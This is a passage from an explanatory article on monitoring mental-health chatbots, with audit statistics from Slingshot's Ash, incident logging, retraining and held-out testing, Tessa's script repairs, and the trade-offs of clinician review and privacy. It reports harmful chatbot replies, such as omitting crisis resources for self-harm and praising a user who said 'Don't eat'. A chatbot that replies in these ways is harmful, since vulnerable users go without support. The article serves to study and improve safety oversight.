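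A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the flagged conversations that Ash's risk detector had missed and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%, based on all the conversations the language model flagged. But the risk detector had already caught 456 of those, and the psychologists found no risk in another 264. In the remaining 80, the chatbot's reply was the last safeguard, and it failed in 3 of them, or almost 4%.

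The psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in all six. The team calculates that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That figure is low mainly because 594 of the 600 conversations contained no such risk. With only six relevant cases, the failure rate among users who do mention suicide or self-harm could be as high as 39%.

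A missing helpline number does not always mean that a chatbot harmed someone. One of the three users had received crisis resources a week earlier and commented that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. The reply may have helped, even though it counted as a failure under the audit's rules.

The audit looked only for suicide and self-harm, so it would not have flagged the case of the fictional man with mania. Four of the audit's six authors work for Slingshot.

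### From an incident to new training data

Monitoring improves a chatbot only if someone acts on the results. Developers first need to define what counts as an incident. None of the 21 teams in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review did this. A useful definition would cover actual harm, replies that could have caused harm, and odd behaviour that breaks no rule, such as Woebot's remark about the hangover.

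Suppose the invented man's sister complains to the company. The **incident log** should include the whole conversation, the model's version and written instructions, any alerts, and what happened afterwards. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a later update has fixed the problem or caused it.

In clinical review, a clinician looks for the earliest reply that should have been different. Here, that is the advice to rest when he can, not the offer to write a list. The clinician and an engineer also need to find the cause. The training data may contain many replies that encourage tired, ambitious people, and software can search for them. Or the chatbot's instructions may call for enthusiasm, in which case the team should change the instructions before adding data.

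If the data is the problem, clinicians write new examples that share the pattern but not the details. One might feature a student who hardly sleeps before exams and believes she has discovered a new law of physics. The examples should also include people who are excited and sleeping well, or the model may learn to treat any happiness as a sign of mania. Inventing the conversations avoids training on the man's own words, which he shared to get help.

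After retraining, the team tests the chatbot on **held-out cases**, which were not in the new training data. These should be full conversations in which the earlier replies are the chatbot's own. If the old version missed the signs of mania in 30 of 50 conversations and the new one misses them in 5, the change has probably worked. Even if the new version missed none in 50 conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

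The team also has to repeat its older tests, because retraining can change replies on other subjects. Scripted chatbots have a milder version of this problem. When Chan and colleagues added a reminder to Tessa, some users could no longer stop it from messaging them.

Their work on the script is still the best-documented example of this loop. Reviewers read the transcripts every month, discussed the problems each week and rewrote the faulty lines. After many of the changes had been made, they read another 26,305 user comments and found only a few minor errors. However, the same team wrote the new lines and judged whether they worked, and it did not measure whether users were better off.

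Some of the repairs were also narrow. When Tessa asked for a healthy eating goal, one user wrote, "Don't eat", and Tessa told them to pat themselves on the back. The new line thanked users for thinking about the question, which removed the praise but still didn't address a user's plan not to eat.

### Who should read the conversations?

Reading everything is practical for a small trial but not for a popular product. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and a clinician needs three minutes to read one. The table compares reading them all with reading the same share that Slingshot's psychologists did:

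| What clinicians read | Conversations a day | Hours of reading a day |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| The share they read in the September audit | 2,760 | 138 |
| The share they read in the December audit | 680 | 34 |

The Tessa team read much faster, going through more than 150,000 messages in at most 60 hours, or about 1.4 seconds each. That was possible partly because reviewers could skim Tessa's familiar lines, whereas a generative chatbot's replies are all new.

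The December figure is lower partly because of a change that Slingshot made because its psychologists couldn't keep up. In September, they read every conversation that the language model had flagged at least once in four readings. In December, they read only those it had flagged at least three times. The September results suggest that this was a reasonable compromise, since none of the 318 conversations with only one or two flags turned out to be a failure.

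Automatic alerts also take up clinicians' time when nobody is in immediate danger. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot with clinician supervision, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found that none required a phone call. The developers had deliberately made the software sensitive and had excluded people with suicidal thoughts from the pilot, so a public product would probably produce a different mix of alerts.

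False alarms can interrupt the user. One person told Tessa that negative conversations about bodies were "only hurting myself". Tessa's crisis software took this literally and asked about suicide, then got stuck in a loop until the user gave up and never came back. Silently alerting a clinician avoids this problem, but help takes longer to reach someone in danger.

Reviewers intrude more on users' privacy when they need more context to detect a harm. A clinician may need only one message to spot an explicit suicide plan, but they would have to read the whole conversation to recognise the man's mania, and they might need weeks of conversations to notice growing dependence.

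With automated triage, staff read fewer conversations, but software still examines every one and may label someone as suicidal. That label is sensitive health information, and the company must decide who can see it and when to delete it. Users should also know about the monitoring before they start. Some will then say less, including people who most need help, but the alternative is letting them believe a conversation is private when it isn't.

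Slingshot used only conversations from people who had agreed to share their data for research. This respects users' choices, but the data may miss problems that are different among people who refuse. The company also kept the transcripts private to protect users, so outsiders can't check its psychologists' decisions. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* argues that oversight should be independent as well as continuous. Outside clinicians could provide this oversight by reading transcripts on the company's systems, without taking copies.

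For most products, the sensible compromise is automated triage for immediate danger, with clinicians on call to read the alerts. Clinicians should also read a small random sample of full conversations from users who have agreed to it. Reading this sample takes little effort and can reveal problems that the software isn't designed to detect. If 1,000 users agree to share a month of conversations, a clinician might notice that several of them have stopped mentioning their friends.
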